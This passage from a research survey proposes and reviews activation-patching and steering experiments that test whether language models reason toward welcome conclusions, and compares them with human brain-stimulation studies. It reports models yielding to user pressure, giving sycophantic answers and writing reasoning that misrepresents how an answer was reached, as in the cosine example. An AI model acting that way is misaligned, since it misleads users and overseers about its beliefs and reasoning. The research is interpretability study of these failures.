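| Donation happens if the sample has | Weight of "quartz" | Weight of "no quartz" |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz | 1.00 (good news) | 0.60 (bad news) |
| No quartz | 0.90 (bad news) | 0.70 (good news) |

An experimenter would conclude from the first row alone that the model strongly favors good news, and from the second alone that it favors bad news. Averaged over both rows, the model gives good news a weight of 0.85 and bad news 0.75, so the wish accounts for a difference of 0.10. The model also gives "quartz" an average weight of 0.95 and "no quartz" 0.65. This larger difference of 0.30 is unrelated to the donation and might come from a tendency to trust detections more than non-detections.

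At a single evidence strength, a wish that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds would look the same as one that changes the weight given to the evidence. Varying the strength separates the two, as with the strong and weak detectors earlier. The logarithm of 8 is three times the logarithm of 2, so changing the likelihood ratios from 2 and 1/2 to 8 and 1/8 should triple the log-odds gap between good and bad news if the wish changes the weight, and leave the gap the same if it adds a fixed amount.

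## Patching: finding where a preference enters the judgement

If a wish adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, there are two possible reasons. The model may have started from a different prior, or it may have reached the same belief and then reported a different one. In symbols:

stated log-odds = prior + w × L + r

Here w is the evidence weight, L is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and r is whatever the report stage adds. A wish could change the prior, w or r. In the rock-sample experiment, an unbiased model should end at 10% after the strong evidence against quartz. A biased model will end at about 15% if the wish adds 0.5 to either the prior or r, or if it cuts w to 0.77.

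Psychologists have used drift-diffusion models to separate the prior from the evidence weight in people. These models treat a decision as a running total of evidence that drifts until it reaches one of two thresholds. A wish can move the starting point, which corresponds to the prior, or change the drift rate, which corresponds to the evidence weight. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* reports both effects. A biased starting point alone would matter less as evidence came in, but a biased weight can make the error grow. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* compares models with and without each bias, and finds that the total drifted faster toward undesirable conclusions when people were under threat. These models have no separate report stage, because researchers fit them to people's answers.

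An experimenter can look for all three effects in a language model by patching. Patching tests whether a difference in activity affects the answer, which subtracting one brain scan from another does not.

### Matching patches to the three explanations

The rock-sample prompts would need one extra sentence, placed after the donation and before the detector's report, to introduce sample K. The experimenter could then copy activations from the neutral run into the motivated run at different places. This is still a proposal, and its predictions are:

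| Where the wish acts | Effect before the detector's report | Effect with a more accurate detector | Patch that should remove most of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Present | The same | The sentence that introduces sample K |
| Evidence weight | Absent | Larger | The detector's report |
| Report stage | Present | The same | Only the last token, in late layers |

A patch at the last token in the final layer always copies the answer, so the case that the preference enters at the report stage depends on the earlier patches failing. The patched layer matters too, because a model might combine the prior with the evidence only at the last token, in its middle layers.

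A patch at the detector's report could also succeed for the wrong reason. Those tokens may encode which answer would be welcome, and that information would affect the answer only at the report stage. To check, the experimenter could copy the motivated activations into a neutral run that ends with a different question, such as whether the user needs a diamond blade to cut sample K. A belief about quartz should affect the recommendation, even though the donation doesn't depend on the blade.

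### How much of the effect one component carries

Let Y(prompt, m) be the log-odds of the model's answer when a chosen component has the activation m. W stands for the motivated prompt and N for the neutral one, and m_W and m_N are the activations that the component normally has in each. The total effect of the motive is:

total effect = Y(W, m_W) − Y(N, m_N)

The experimenter can measure the component's part in two ways:

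motivated into neutral = Y(N, m_W) − Y(N, m_N)

neutral into motivated = Y(W, m_W) − Y(W, m_N)

Copying the component's activation from the motivated run into the neutral run shows how much of the effect the component can produce by itself. The reverse copy shows how much of the effect disappears without the component's contribution.

These can give very different answers. Suppose the log-odds are −2.2 in the neutral run and −1.3 in the motivated run, so the total effect is 0.9. The motivated activation raises the neutral run to −2.0, which is 22% of the total. The neutral activation lowers the motivated run to −1.9, which is 67% of the total. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between the two measurements is an interaction:

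interaction = Y(W, m_W) − Y(N, m_W) − Y(W, m_N) + Y(N, m_N)

In the example, the interaction is 0.4. A positive interaction means the component contributes more when the rest of the model is also in its motivated state. For instance, the component might reduce the weight of evidence only if another component indicates that the evidence is unwelcome.

Interactions tend to be smaller when the two prompts are more alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by each measurement. In GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use to test these methods, the rankings correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On a task with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. This is another reason to use rock-sample prompts that differ by a single letter.

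### Working backward from a suggested answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known study of a model's internals during what has been called motivated reasoning. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

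The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote 0.8, the value that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. (The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.) Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation by breaking the model's activity into features, components that each tend to respond to something recognizable, such as the number 5. The features showed that the model used the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 to work out the intermediate step, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

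They tested this by inhibiting the features. Inhibiting those for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the answer away from 0.8. Inhibiting those for "4 / 5 → 0.8" or for saying "8" made the model less likely to begin its answer with an 8. In each case, later features in the chain also became less active.

When the model couldn't do the calculation, changing the user's suggested answer consistently made its reasoning end at the new suggestion. But when the problem required the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate, the model computed the square root of 64 and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way.

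As with the hinted questions described earlier, a reader with no preferred answer might also rely on the suggestion, and nothing in the prompt makes 4 desirable. The experiment does establish that the written reasoning misrepresents how the model got its answer, since it presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why the model attends to the suggestion. They suspect that features related to sycophancy or to using hints are involved, but their method doesn't trace what directs the model's attention, which is the step where a preference would most likely enter.

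A proposed variant would replace the user's suggested answer with a stake in the answer. The user would say that they haven't worked out the answer, and that a charity will receive a donation if it is above 4. The result would be much closer to motivated reasoning if features for the 4 still shaped the intermediate step, and if their effect reversed when the donation required an answer below 4.

### Pressure and evidence from the same user

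A user who disagrees with a model puts pressure on it, but may also have good reason to disagree. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, separate pressure from evidence by stating how reliable the user is. In each episode, the model has to work out which of two equally likely states is true from signals with stated likelihood ratios. If the user is right with probability q, their testimony has this likelihood ratio:

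likelihood ratio = q / (1 − q)

When a user disagrees, a Bayesian shifts their log-odds by 2.20 if the user is right 90% of the time, and not at all if the user is right half the time. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the user's accuracy, and we can calculate the correct belief exactly.

Each model first committed to an answer. Pressure without evidence then made Qwen2.5-7B change 77% of its answers and Qwen2.5-3B change 91%. Matched changes to the style of the prompt or the user's prestige had no effect. When the evidence reversed, the 7B model changed 98% of its answers and the 3B model changed 92%.

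They were much worse at using the stated reliability. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 60% of the time when the user who disagreed was described as an expert, and 54% of the time when the user was described as no better than chance. For the 3B model, both figures were 92%. Yang and Yeung describe this as trusting an unreliable user too much, which is a failure to weigh evidence.

They then patched Qwen2.5-7B at the point where it had finished reasoning and was about to answer. Copying in the activation from a run with the opposite answer changed the answer 95% of the time. Copying from a different run with the same answer changed it only 3% of the time, so the disturbance from patching did not explain the effect. The effect appeared abruptly at layer 24 of 28. Sixteen directions in activation space were enough to transfer most of it.

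This shows where a late patch can transfer an answer, but not where the pressure had its effect, because the two runs in the main comparison differed in their answers, whatever the cause. To find where pressure has its effect, one would have to compare prompts that differ only in pressure and look for the earliest patch that affects the answer.

Yang and Yeung also tried removing information instead of replacing it. Removing it from a single layer did little damage, but removing the 16 directions from layers 24 to 27 reduced accuracy to 53%, about chance. Removing a random set of 16 directions with similar variance also reduced accuracy to 53%, so the result is not evidence that the chosen directions are specially necessary.

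Splitting a patch into two parts gave better evidence. The part in the chosen directions made the model resist pressure 90% of the time. With a change of the same size outside those directions, the model resisted 38% of the time, compared with 28% without intervention in the main evaluation. The chosen directions therefore account for most of the patch's effect, although the removal test couldn't show that the model depends on them.

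### Copying the answer the model would have given

Yang and Yeung used these results to build a correction. They run the model on the same prompt with the pressure deleted and the evidence kept, then copy the activations from layers 24 to 27 into the pressured run. They compared this with other ways of making the model resist pressure while still responding to evidence:

| Method | Resists pressure | Updates on evidence |
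|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28% | 88% |
| Steering along one fixed direction | 53% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning only to resist pressure | 100% | 1% |
| Copying from the pressure-free run | 100% | 100% |
| A trained module that needs no second run | 73% | 97% |

Copying appears to work perfectly because it mostly replaces the pressured answer with the one the model would have given without pressure. Yang and Yeung call the result an upper bound, since it requires knowing which words to delete. Copying also removed every change of answer on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had given in to pressure between 58% and 90% of the time. When the activations came from a different question's run, resistance was only 33 to 38%, so the content of the copied activations mattered.

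The steering result comes from only 40 episodes, but the trade-off fits other evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) computed one direction from how pressure changed a model's activations and another from how genuine evidence changed them. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all the models and datasets they tested. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding to pressure were also among the 50 most involved in learning from evidence. When two directions are this similar, steering against one will usually weaken the other.

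### Whether the belief survives the pressure

Yang and Yeung call the changed answers a failure at the report stage, because the model's underlying belief "remains recoverable." By belief they mean the answer the model gives when nobody is pressuring it. That answer comes from a separate run, so it can't show whether pressure changed what the model represents as true or only what it reports.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) supports their interpretation, reporting that patching identifies many of the same attention heads for sycophancy and for lying in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. But *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* points out that the heads were found by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones, so they may respond to truthfulness in general.

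Patching experiments that change only the user's opinion suggest an earlier effect. The *Tracing mechanisms* experiments used questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until a user stated a wrong answer. Copying the last token's activation from the run without the opinion began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12 of 32. A control experiment swapped the letters attached to two options, which changes the correct letter without introducing an opinion. Patching in the control had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model begins to retrieve its answer. The opinion therefore influenced the computation before the model had a finished answer to misreport.

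By contrast, Yang and Yeung locate the relevant activations in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 28. Both results could be correct, because the tasks differ and Yang and Yeung patched after the model had reasoned. The later site may only be where the answer becomes easy to copy.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also studied Llama-3.1-8B in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They converted each layer's activations into scores for the possible answers and found that, when the user had stated a wrong opinion, the model did not develop a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer. This is some evidence against the idea that the model settles on the truth and then hides it, although the method can miss information that isn't yet in the form of an answer. Copying activations from the plain run into the run with the user's opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the reverse direction raised it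 to 47%. Because they patched the last layer, these results are weaker evidence about when the opinion takes effect.

A model may also change its answer with very little weighing of evidence. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, replaced persuasive passages with neutral sentences and patched each component in turn. In Llama-3, most of the effect passed through a few attention heads, the most important in layer 17. These heads copy whichever answer option they attend to. Keywords in the persuasive passage redirect their attention from the correct option to the wrong one, and the output then switches abruptly. If this is how a model responds to an argument, a gradual evidence weight may describe its average behavior but not any step in its computation.

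Different kinds of pressure may also work through different mechanisms. In the *Tracing mechanisms* experiments, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same whether the user named an answer or only described it. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an alternative, only four of the ten were the same, and some of the new heads appeared to suppress the model's original answer.

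Larger models seem to treat a user's opinion mostly as information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models false claims from various sources. The models followed a claim more often when its source was described as more accurate, and usually sided with a credible source over the user. Telling them that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference, which is hard to explain if they were agreeing to please the user. These results also cast doubt on whether findings from Yang and Yeung's models, which had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, apply to the strongest models.

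None of these explanations makes the behavior motivated reasoning, because pressure can give a model a reason to say that something is true without giving it a reason to want it to be true. If the model keeps its belief and changes only its report, it is misreporting. If it is persuaded because it gives a user's word too much weight, it is misjudging the evidence, and it would do so whichever answer it preferred.

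The most useful part of Yang and Yeung's design is the witness's stated reliability, which could be combined with a real stake. A proposed version would keep the witness and the known posterior, remove the pressure, and make a donation depend on which state is true. Any difference between the answers with opposite donations would then be due to the model's preference about which state is true, and patching could be used to find where that preference enters the judgement.

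### Backup pathways

A patch can miss an important component because another component takes over its function. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied an attention head in GPT-2 small that helps the model complete sentences with the correct one of two names. Adding the head's normal activation to an altered run raised the score for the correct name by 2.58, but replacing that activation in a normal run lowered the score by only 0.29. An experimenter who tried only the second patch might conclude that the head hardly mattered.

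*The Hydra Effect* (2023), an early paper on this kind of self-repair, distinguishes a component's direct effect on the output from its total effect, which also includes how later components respond. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that later components are compensating.

One remedy is to patch several components together, but the combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues altered the 26 heads known to perform the name task, the score fell by 4.75. When they altered all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push the model toward the right name when the 26 are intact, but toward the wrong name when the 26 are altered.

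Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why patching one place at a time can't detect some of these interactions. Suppose component A feeds component B. When an experimenter patches A, B recalculates its output from the new A. When they patch B, A keeps its original value. They never see a changed A together with a B set independently of it. The missing comparison is:

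[Y(A new, B new) − Y(A new, B old)] − [Y(A old, B new) − Y(A old, B old)]

This is zero if B has the same effect whatever A does. When Kadu and colleagues ran the comparison on two heads from the name task, changing A altered B's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size, so patching B alone would have been a good guide there. In an experiment on wishes, A could be a component that carries the donation, and B one that carries the detector's result. If the wish changes the evidence weight, the comparison should not be zero.

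### Activations that no prompt would produce

Patching combines activations from different runs into a state that might never occur normally, even when both runs are real. The risk is greater if the experimenter replaces an activation with an average over many prompts, because that average may not occur on any single prompt. The answer could change because the patch disrupted the model, as probably happened when Yang and Yeung removed random directions.

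Patching only a few directions mixes patched and original activations, and the mixture can change the answer in the expected way through a pathway that is dormant in normal use, as Kadu and colleagues note from earlier work. Random directions are a poor control for this, because they may not activate that pathway. The result would be more convincing if patching the component's whole activation had a similar effect, and if the chosen directions already differed between unpatched motivated and neutral runs. That difference alone would not be enough, since probes can recover a hint from activations even when it doesn't change the answer.

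### Prompts that do not line up

To patch a token, the experimenter needs a matching token in the other run. A prompt with a user's opinion is longer than one without it, so the *Tracing mechanisms* experiments patched only the last token, which has the same role in both. Patching only that token can't show what happened at the tokens of the question or the evidence. The rock-sample prompts avoid this problem as long as "K" and "M" are each a single token, because every other token then has a match.

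Patching is harder to interpret when the model writes a chain of thought before answering. The text in the two runs may differ from the first sentence on, and any bias may already be in that text by the time the model answers. A late patch can overwrite the answer without showing whether the reasoning that led to it was biased.

The experimenter could instead treat the whole chain of thought as the component, pasting the neutral run's reasoning after the motivated prompt and the motivated run's reasoning after the neutral prompt. The same formulas apply, with m standing for the text. Suppose the motivated answer is 21% and the neutral answer is 10%. If the neutral prompt gives 20% when followed by the motivated reasoning, nearly all of the wish's effect can pass through what the model wrote. If it still gives 10%, the text isn't enough to produce the effect. This is also a proposal, and pasted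 reasoning can be as unnatural as a patched activation. The motivated reasoning might mention a donation that the neutral prompt attaches to a different sample, so the experimenter should use only texts that make sense after both prompts.

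## Steering compared with stimulating or medicating the brain

Researchers can intervene directly on human brains as well as on models, and they have changed how people update their beliefs by doing so. Tali Sharot's group published two such experiments in 2012. Both used the task in which people estimate their risk of various misfortunes, see the average risk, and estimate again.

### A magnetic coil and a dose of L-DOPA

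Sharot, Kanai and colleagues (2012), in *Selectively altering belief formation in the human brain*, used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head disrupts activity in the tissue beneath it. They randomly assigned 30 people to three groups of ten. One group received stimulation of the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region at the side of the frontal lobe, another received it on the right, and the third received it at a control site at the back of the head. Stimulation lasted 40 seconds, and the task began five minutes later. The mean updates, in percentage points, were:

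| Site | Good news | Bad news | People who updated more on good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left inferior frontal gyrus | 13.0 | 15.0 | 4 of 10 |
| Right inferior frontal gyrus | 14.3 | 6.7 | 10 of 10 |
| Control site | 13.2 | 8.9 | 9 of 10 |

Stimulating the left side removed the asymmetry by making people respond more to bad news. Their response to good news did not change, although an earlier scanning study had linked activity in this region to good news. The scanning result was therefore a poor guide to what disrupting the region would do, much as successfully probing a model for information doesn't show how the model uses it.

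Each group had only ten people. In half the trials, people estimated the chance that an event would happen, and the control group updated almost equally on good and bad news (9.7 and 8.9 points), so there was little asymmetry to remove. Most of the asymmetry came from the trials about avoiding the event, though the difference between the two kinds of trial was not statistically significant.

In *How Dopamine Enhances an Optimism Bias in Humans*, Sharot, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012) gave 21 people 150 mg of L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels in the brain, on one day and a placebo on another, a week apart. On L-DOPA, 76% of participants updated less after bad news than on the placebo, while updates after good news were about the same. Citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, had no detectable effect on another 19 people. However, the researchers counted any change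 between the two estimates as an update, even one away from the average, so erratic answers would look like learning.

The statistical objections to this task are weaker here than against the original finding, because a scoring artifact should affect treated and untreated people alike if their first estimates are similar, as they were in the stimulation study.

Other researchers have tried more directly to change how much weight people give to evidence. Niu, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *Transcranial stimulation over right inferior frontal gyrus* that stimulation made people give more weight to private information when they made decisions in sequence.

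### What remains coarse in people

Sharot's group used a scan of each person's brain to aim the coil, but the coil was five centimeters across, too wide to act on only one circuit. They suggest that suppressing the left side may have released the right side from inhibition. L-DOPA is less precise than the coil because it can act wherever the brain uses dopamine.

The researchers also could not check whether a stronger intervention had a larger effect, because everyone in the stimulation study received pulses at 40% of the machine's maximum output and everyone who took L-DOPA received 150 mg. They did not measure blood levels of L-DOPA or citalopram, so they could not rule out that the citalopram dose was too low to have an effect.

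The researchers checked for side effects and found that L-DOPA did not affect mood or reaction times but improved memory for good news, which they adjusted for statistically. Participants had completed an unrelated brain-scanning experiment before the task on both days.

The researchers also could not test the same person twice from the same state, because people remember what they have read. The drug study therefore had to use different misfortunes on each day, and the stimulation study compared different people. With a model, an experimenter can run the same prompt without steering and then at twenty steering strengths, changing nothing else.

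### Building a direction for a motive

Steering a model with a wish about what is true is still a proposal. The experimenter would write many pairs of prompts that differ only in which outcome is welcome. In one pair, the user donates to charity if a rock sample contains quartz, or donates if it doesn't. Both prompts then end with the same sentence, which states the claim the model will assess. The experimenter saves the activations at the end of that sentence, before the model sees any evidence, and averages the differences:

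v = average over pairs of [h(claim welcome) − h(claim unwelcome)]

In half the pairs, the claim should be negative, for example that a bridge has no cracks. Otherwise v might represent the presence of something rather than the wish.

To steer the model, the experimenter adds αv to its activations while it reads a neutral prompt, where v is the average activation for the welcome versions minus the average for the unwelcome versions. If the neutral prompt lies halfway between the two, α = 0.5 should imitate a wish that the claim is true, and α = −0.5 a wish that it is false.

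The direction must first distinguish welcome from unwelcome claims in scenarios that the experimenter did not use to build it. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that would predict whether a model was about to abandon a correct answer under pressure. In a pilot with 52 examples, their direction for Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUC of 0.81 on the examples used to build it, but only 0.53 on new questions. Each activation had 1,536 numbers, so averaging could separate almost any two small groups of examples. With more data, the best AUC on new questions was still only 0.58. The same method achieved an AUC of 1.00 at detecting whether the prompt contained any pressure, so it could find a clear direction when one existed.

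To count as a motive, the direction must also affect choices. To test this, the experimenter could let the steered model choose between two otherwise equal actions, one of which would make the claim true. The task-preference direction in Gemma-3-27B passed a similar test, but for tasks rather than facts.

### Crossing steering with evidence

The decisive test steers the model while it reads equally strong evidence for and against the claim. All the numbers in this example are invented. The model starts at 50%, and a detector's report has a likelihood ratio of 4 if it supports the claim and 1/4 if it opposes it. The experimenter steers toward wanting the claim to be true, so the supporting report is welcome. For each report, the effect of steering is:

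effect = log-odds with steering − log-odds without steering

The last column below is the effect after the welcome report minus the effect after the unwelcome one:

| What steering does | No report | Welcome report | Unwelcome report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Adds 0.5 to the log-odds | 62% | 87% | 29% | 0 |
| Cuts the weight of unwelcome evidence to 0.6 | 50% | 80% | 30% | −0.55 |
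| Cuts the weight of all evidence to 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 30% | −1.11 |
| Raises the welcome weight to 1.3 and lowers the unwelcome weight to 0.7 | 50% | 86% | 27% | 0 |

If steering shifts the answer equally after both reports, it has probably changed the prior or biased the answer. If the shifts differ, steering has probably changed the evidence weight.

Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount shifts both answers equally, just as a changed prior or a biased answer would. The condition with no report separates these cases, because only a changed prior or a biased answer would have an effect there. The welcome report helps check whether steering has simply made the model worse at using evidence, since that report might then have less effect too.

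In the stimulation study, the stimulation seems to have changed how much weight people gave to evidence. Compared with the control group, people who received stimulation on the left updated 6.1 points more after bad news and 0.2 points less after good news. Their first estimates, also made after the stimulation, did not differ from the control group's. But the good and bad news were not equally strong in log-odds, since first estimates averaged about 45% before good news and 20% before bad news.

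### Why steering tends to act like a prior

A simple calculation shows what to expect from steering by default. Suppose later layers read the log-odds of a claim from the activations as u·h + b, where u is a list of weights and b is a constant. After steering, they read:

u·(h + αv) + b = (u·h + b) + α(u·v)

The added term α(u·v) does not depend on the evidence, so steering only at the last token, after the model has already weighed the evidence, will almost certainly produce a constant shift. To test whether steering changes how much weight the model gives the evidence, the experimenter must also steer in earlier layers, while the model is processing the report.

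Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found constant shifts of this kind. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of how a certain persona, such as a psychopath, would answer yes-or-no questions. They also steered the model toward or away from the persona, then measured how likely its next answer was to fit. Their formula was:

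log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−k)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Since no term multiplies m by N, steering changes the prior but not the weight of the examples. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with results not used to fit it.

This is the same kind of experiment as the proposed test, but its examples always supported the persona, so it did not compare evidence for and against. The examples were also evidence about which character to play, rather than about a fact. Still, equal shifts from a motive direction would be unsurprising, and unequal shifts would be much more informative.

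### Plausible conclusions and valid arguments

The nearest completed experiment, reported in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2026), tested how ten open-weight models judge syllogisms, which are logical arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false. For example, the false conclusion "some dogs are cats" follows from the premises "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs".

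When the models answered without reasoning first, they often confused validity with truth. Qwen2.5-32B recognized every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false one. It rejected 98% of invalid arguments with false conclusions, but only 68% of those with true ones. The bias, measured as the average of these two gaps, was 35 points, and it fell to about 10 points when the model wrote out its reasoning.

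Bertolazzi and colleagues then computed a validity vector, the average activation when a model judged an argument valid minus the average when it judged one invalid. They computed a plausibility vector the same way from judgments of whether single statements were true. In their two main models, the cosine similarity of these vectors was between 0.48 and 0.64. The validity vector's similarity to vectors for two unrelated judgments, one of them whether a request was harmless, was between −0.17 and 0.13.

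Next, they steered the models' validity judgments with the plausibility vector, adding it when a model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracting it when it was going to answer "valid." This reversed more than 75% of the answers in at least one layer in nine of the ten models, and about half in the other, Qwen3-4B. The validity vector could also reverse plausibility judgments. Models whose validity and plausibility vectors were more similar tended to be more biased, by about 5.6 points for each 0.1 increase in similarity.

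They could also reduce the bias. They subtracted the average activation during the plausibility task from the average during the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added it to the activations while the models judged arguments. At the best layer, this cut Qwen2.5-32B's bias from 35 points to 7 and slightly improved its accuracy.

The experiment has most of the features needed to test motivated reasoning. The judgment has a correct answer, the truth of the conclusion shouldn't affect it, and the researchers could directly manipulate the model's representation of that truth. But a conclusion can be plausible without being desirable, as when a patient thinks a tumor is probably malignant and desperately hopes it isn't. Plausibility reflects prior belief, so this result is closer to confirmation bias than to motivated reasoning.

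It is also unclear whether steering changed how the models assessed the arguments or only their verdicts, since it worked best in late layers and "valid" and "true" are both favorable verdicts. A proposed experiment would add the plausibility vector while a model judges valid and invalid arguments. If the log-odds of "valid" rose equally for both kinds of argument, the vector would be biasing the answer. If the gap between the two kinds shrank, the model would be giving less weight to the logic. A proposed version for wishes would use invented categories, so that no conclusion is more plausible than another, and make a donation depend on whether the conclusion is true.

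### Steering with fear

An emotion from an unrelated source, unlike the plausibility of a conclusion, carries no information about whether the conclusion is true. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) used photographs of frightening and neutral scenes to compute a fear direction in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, then added the direction while the model inspected photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes. The model identified 76% of the unsafe buildings, up from 27%. Subtracting the direction stopped it from calling any building unsafe. A random direction and a happiness direction of the same length had no significant effect.

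Zhou separated two explanations with signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. d′ measures how well the model distinguishes unsafe buildings from the rest, and c measures how much evidence it needs to call one unsafe. Steering with the fear direction lowered c by 1.52 and d′ by 0.49, so the model called buildings unsafe on less evidence but was no better at telling which ones were. These figures imply that it also wrongly called about 36% of the other buildings unsafe, compared with none before.

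The model first described the damage and then used its description to rate the building. Steering only the description produced 94% of the change in c, so fear seems to have mainly changed how the model described the damage, rather than how it turned that description into a rating. An experiment on wishes could use the same two stages to separate a biased reading of the evidence from a biased conclusion.

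Steering with emotions may not affect every kind of judgment. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B with several emotions. Fear made it act as if small and moderate chances of winning a gamble were lower than stated. They inferred this from the model's choices, so it could reflect caution about gambling rather than a changed belief. In a task closer to weighing evidence, the model read balanced facts about a possible violation and a cue that invited stereotyping. Neither anger nor sadness reliably changed its judgment. Tak and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning before every answer may have prevented an effect.

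### Agreement with everything

A direction intended to change one kind of judgment may affect many others. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, computed a direction in Llama-3-8B from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing with users. Adding it cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both of two opposing opinions. It also cut agreement by 14% on established facts, such as the Earth being round. A test that used only false or debatable opinions would have missed this side effect.

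The two kinds of agreement started at similar rates (93% and 96%), so the direction did not shift all answers equally. This is a problem for the steering-by-evidence test, because a prompt with unwelcome evidence might simply be easier to steer than one with welcome evidence. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with v reversed, as the rock-sample experiment reversed the donation, and check that the difference depends on the wish rather than the report.

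Steering can also make a model favor a particular answer word. To check for this, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares steering the whole conversation with steering only the prompt or only the model's turn, and reverses the order of the answer options. In an experiment on wishes, an effect that appears only when the experimenter steers the model's turn would suggest that steering acts at the report stage.

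Even a direction with a specific effect might not be the one that normally causes the behavior. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) finds that ready-made directions for personas such as a skeptic rival a direction built to reduce sycophancy. Aamir and Bin Adil put the persona directions' effect at 68 to 98% of the targeted direction's, even though they point mostly elsewhere in activation space. If steering with a motive direction biased the model's judgment, that would show that the model can be biased in this way, but the experimenter would still need patching to show that an ordinary wish acts through the same direction.

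### Disruption and dose

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) shows why steering experiments need random directions as a control. The researchers steered models on questions about what characters believe. When a character's belief was true, accuracy was 64% with the chosen direction, 86% with a random direction, 78% with a direction computed from shuffled labels, and 98% with another control direction. The lower accuracy with the random and shuffled-label directions suggests that even meaningless directions can noticeably reduce accuracy.

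The same paper shows why tests of general ability should resemble the main task. Steering by addition left the most probable next token unchanged on 99% of unrelated prompts about facts, arithmetic, language and code. But adding the chosen direction lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.63 on simple questions about where something was, with no beliefs involved. For the rock samples, a suitable check would test whether the steered model can still do Bayesian arithmetic about an outcome nobody cares about.

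The experimenter should also report results for a range of steering strengths. In Buchan's experiment, most answers remained usable up to α = 2, but by α = 4 nearly a third or more were unusable. If a bias appears only near the strength at which answers break down, it is more likely to come from damage to the model than from motivation.

The same steering strength α can be a very different dose in different models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) used similar strengths in nine models, and the change in the target emotion's activation ranged from 16 to 7,591. Matching doses by their effect on choices would be better, for instance by setting α so that each steered model picks the favored outcome 90% of the time.

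### Uneven effects and stray topics

An average effect can hide individual effects in opposite directions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but results varied widely, and individual answers often moved the wrong way. Steering worked better when the activation differences between training pairs pointed in similar directions, which experimenters can check in advance. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that better training prompts can't solve the problem, because some behaviors are not represented along a single direction. The same could be true of wishes, so a null result from steering would not show that wishes have no influence on the model's judgment.

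The effect of steering also depends on the surrounding prompt. Buchan's direction reduced agreement with established facts by 3% when the prompt set up a casual chat between friends, and by 30% when it was a neutral question. Experimenters should therefore test several wordings and report the effect for each scenario as well as the average.

Finally, steering might inject a topic or a mood instead of a motive. A direction built only from donations could steer a model toward the topic of charity, and one built from pleasant outcomes could make it cheerful about everything. Related concepts are hard to separate. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering toward sadness also changed how strongly a model believed that a story involved anger. Zhou anticipated a similar problem. A fear direction built from pictures of disasters might partly represent rubble, so he removed such pictures, which made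 up 45% of the frightening ones, before computing the direction.

An experimenter could build a motive direction v from prompts where the stakes are donations, then test it where the stakes are different, such as which task the model will do next. They could also include two unrelated claims in the same prompt and make only one of them welcome. A cheerful mood should affect the model's judgment of both claims, whereas a motive should affect only its judgment of the welcome one.
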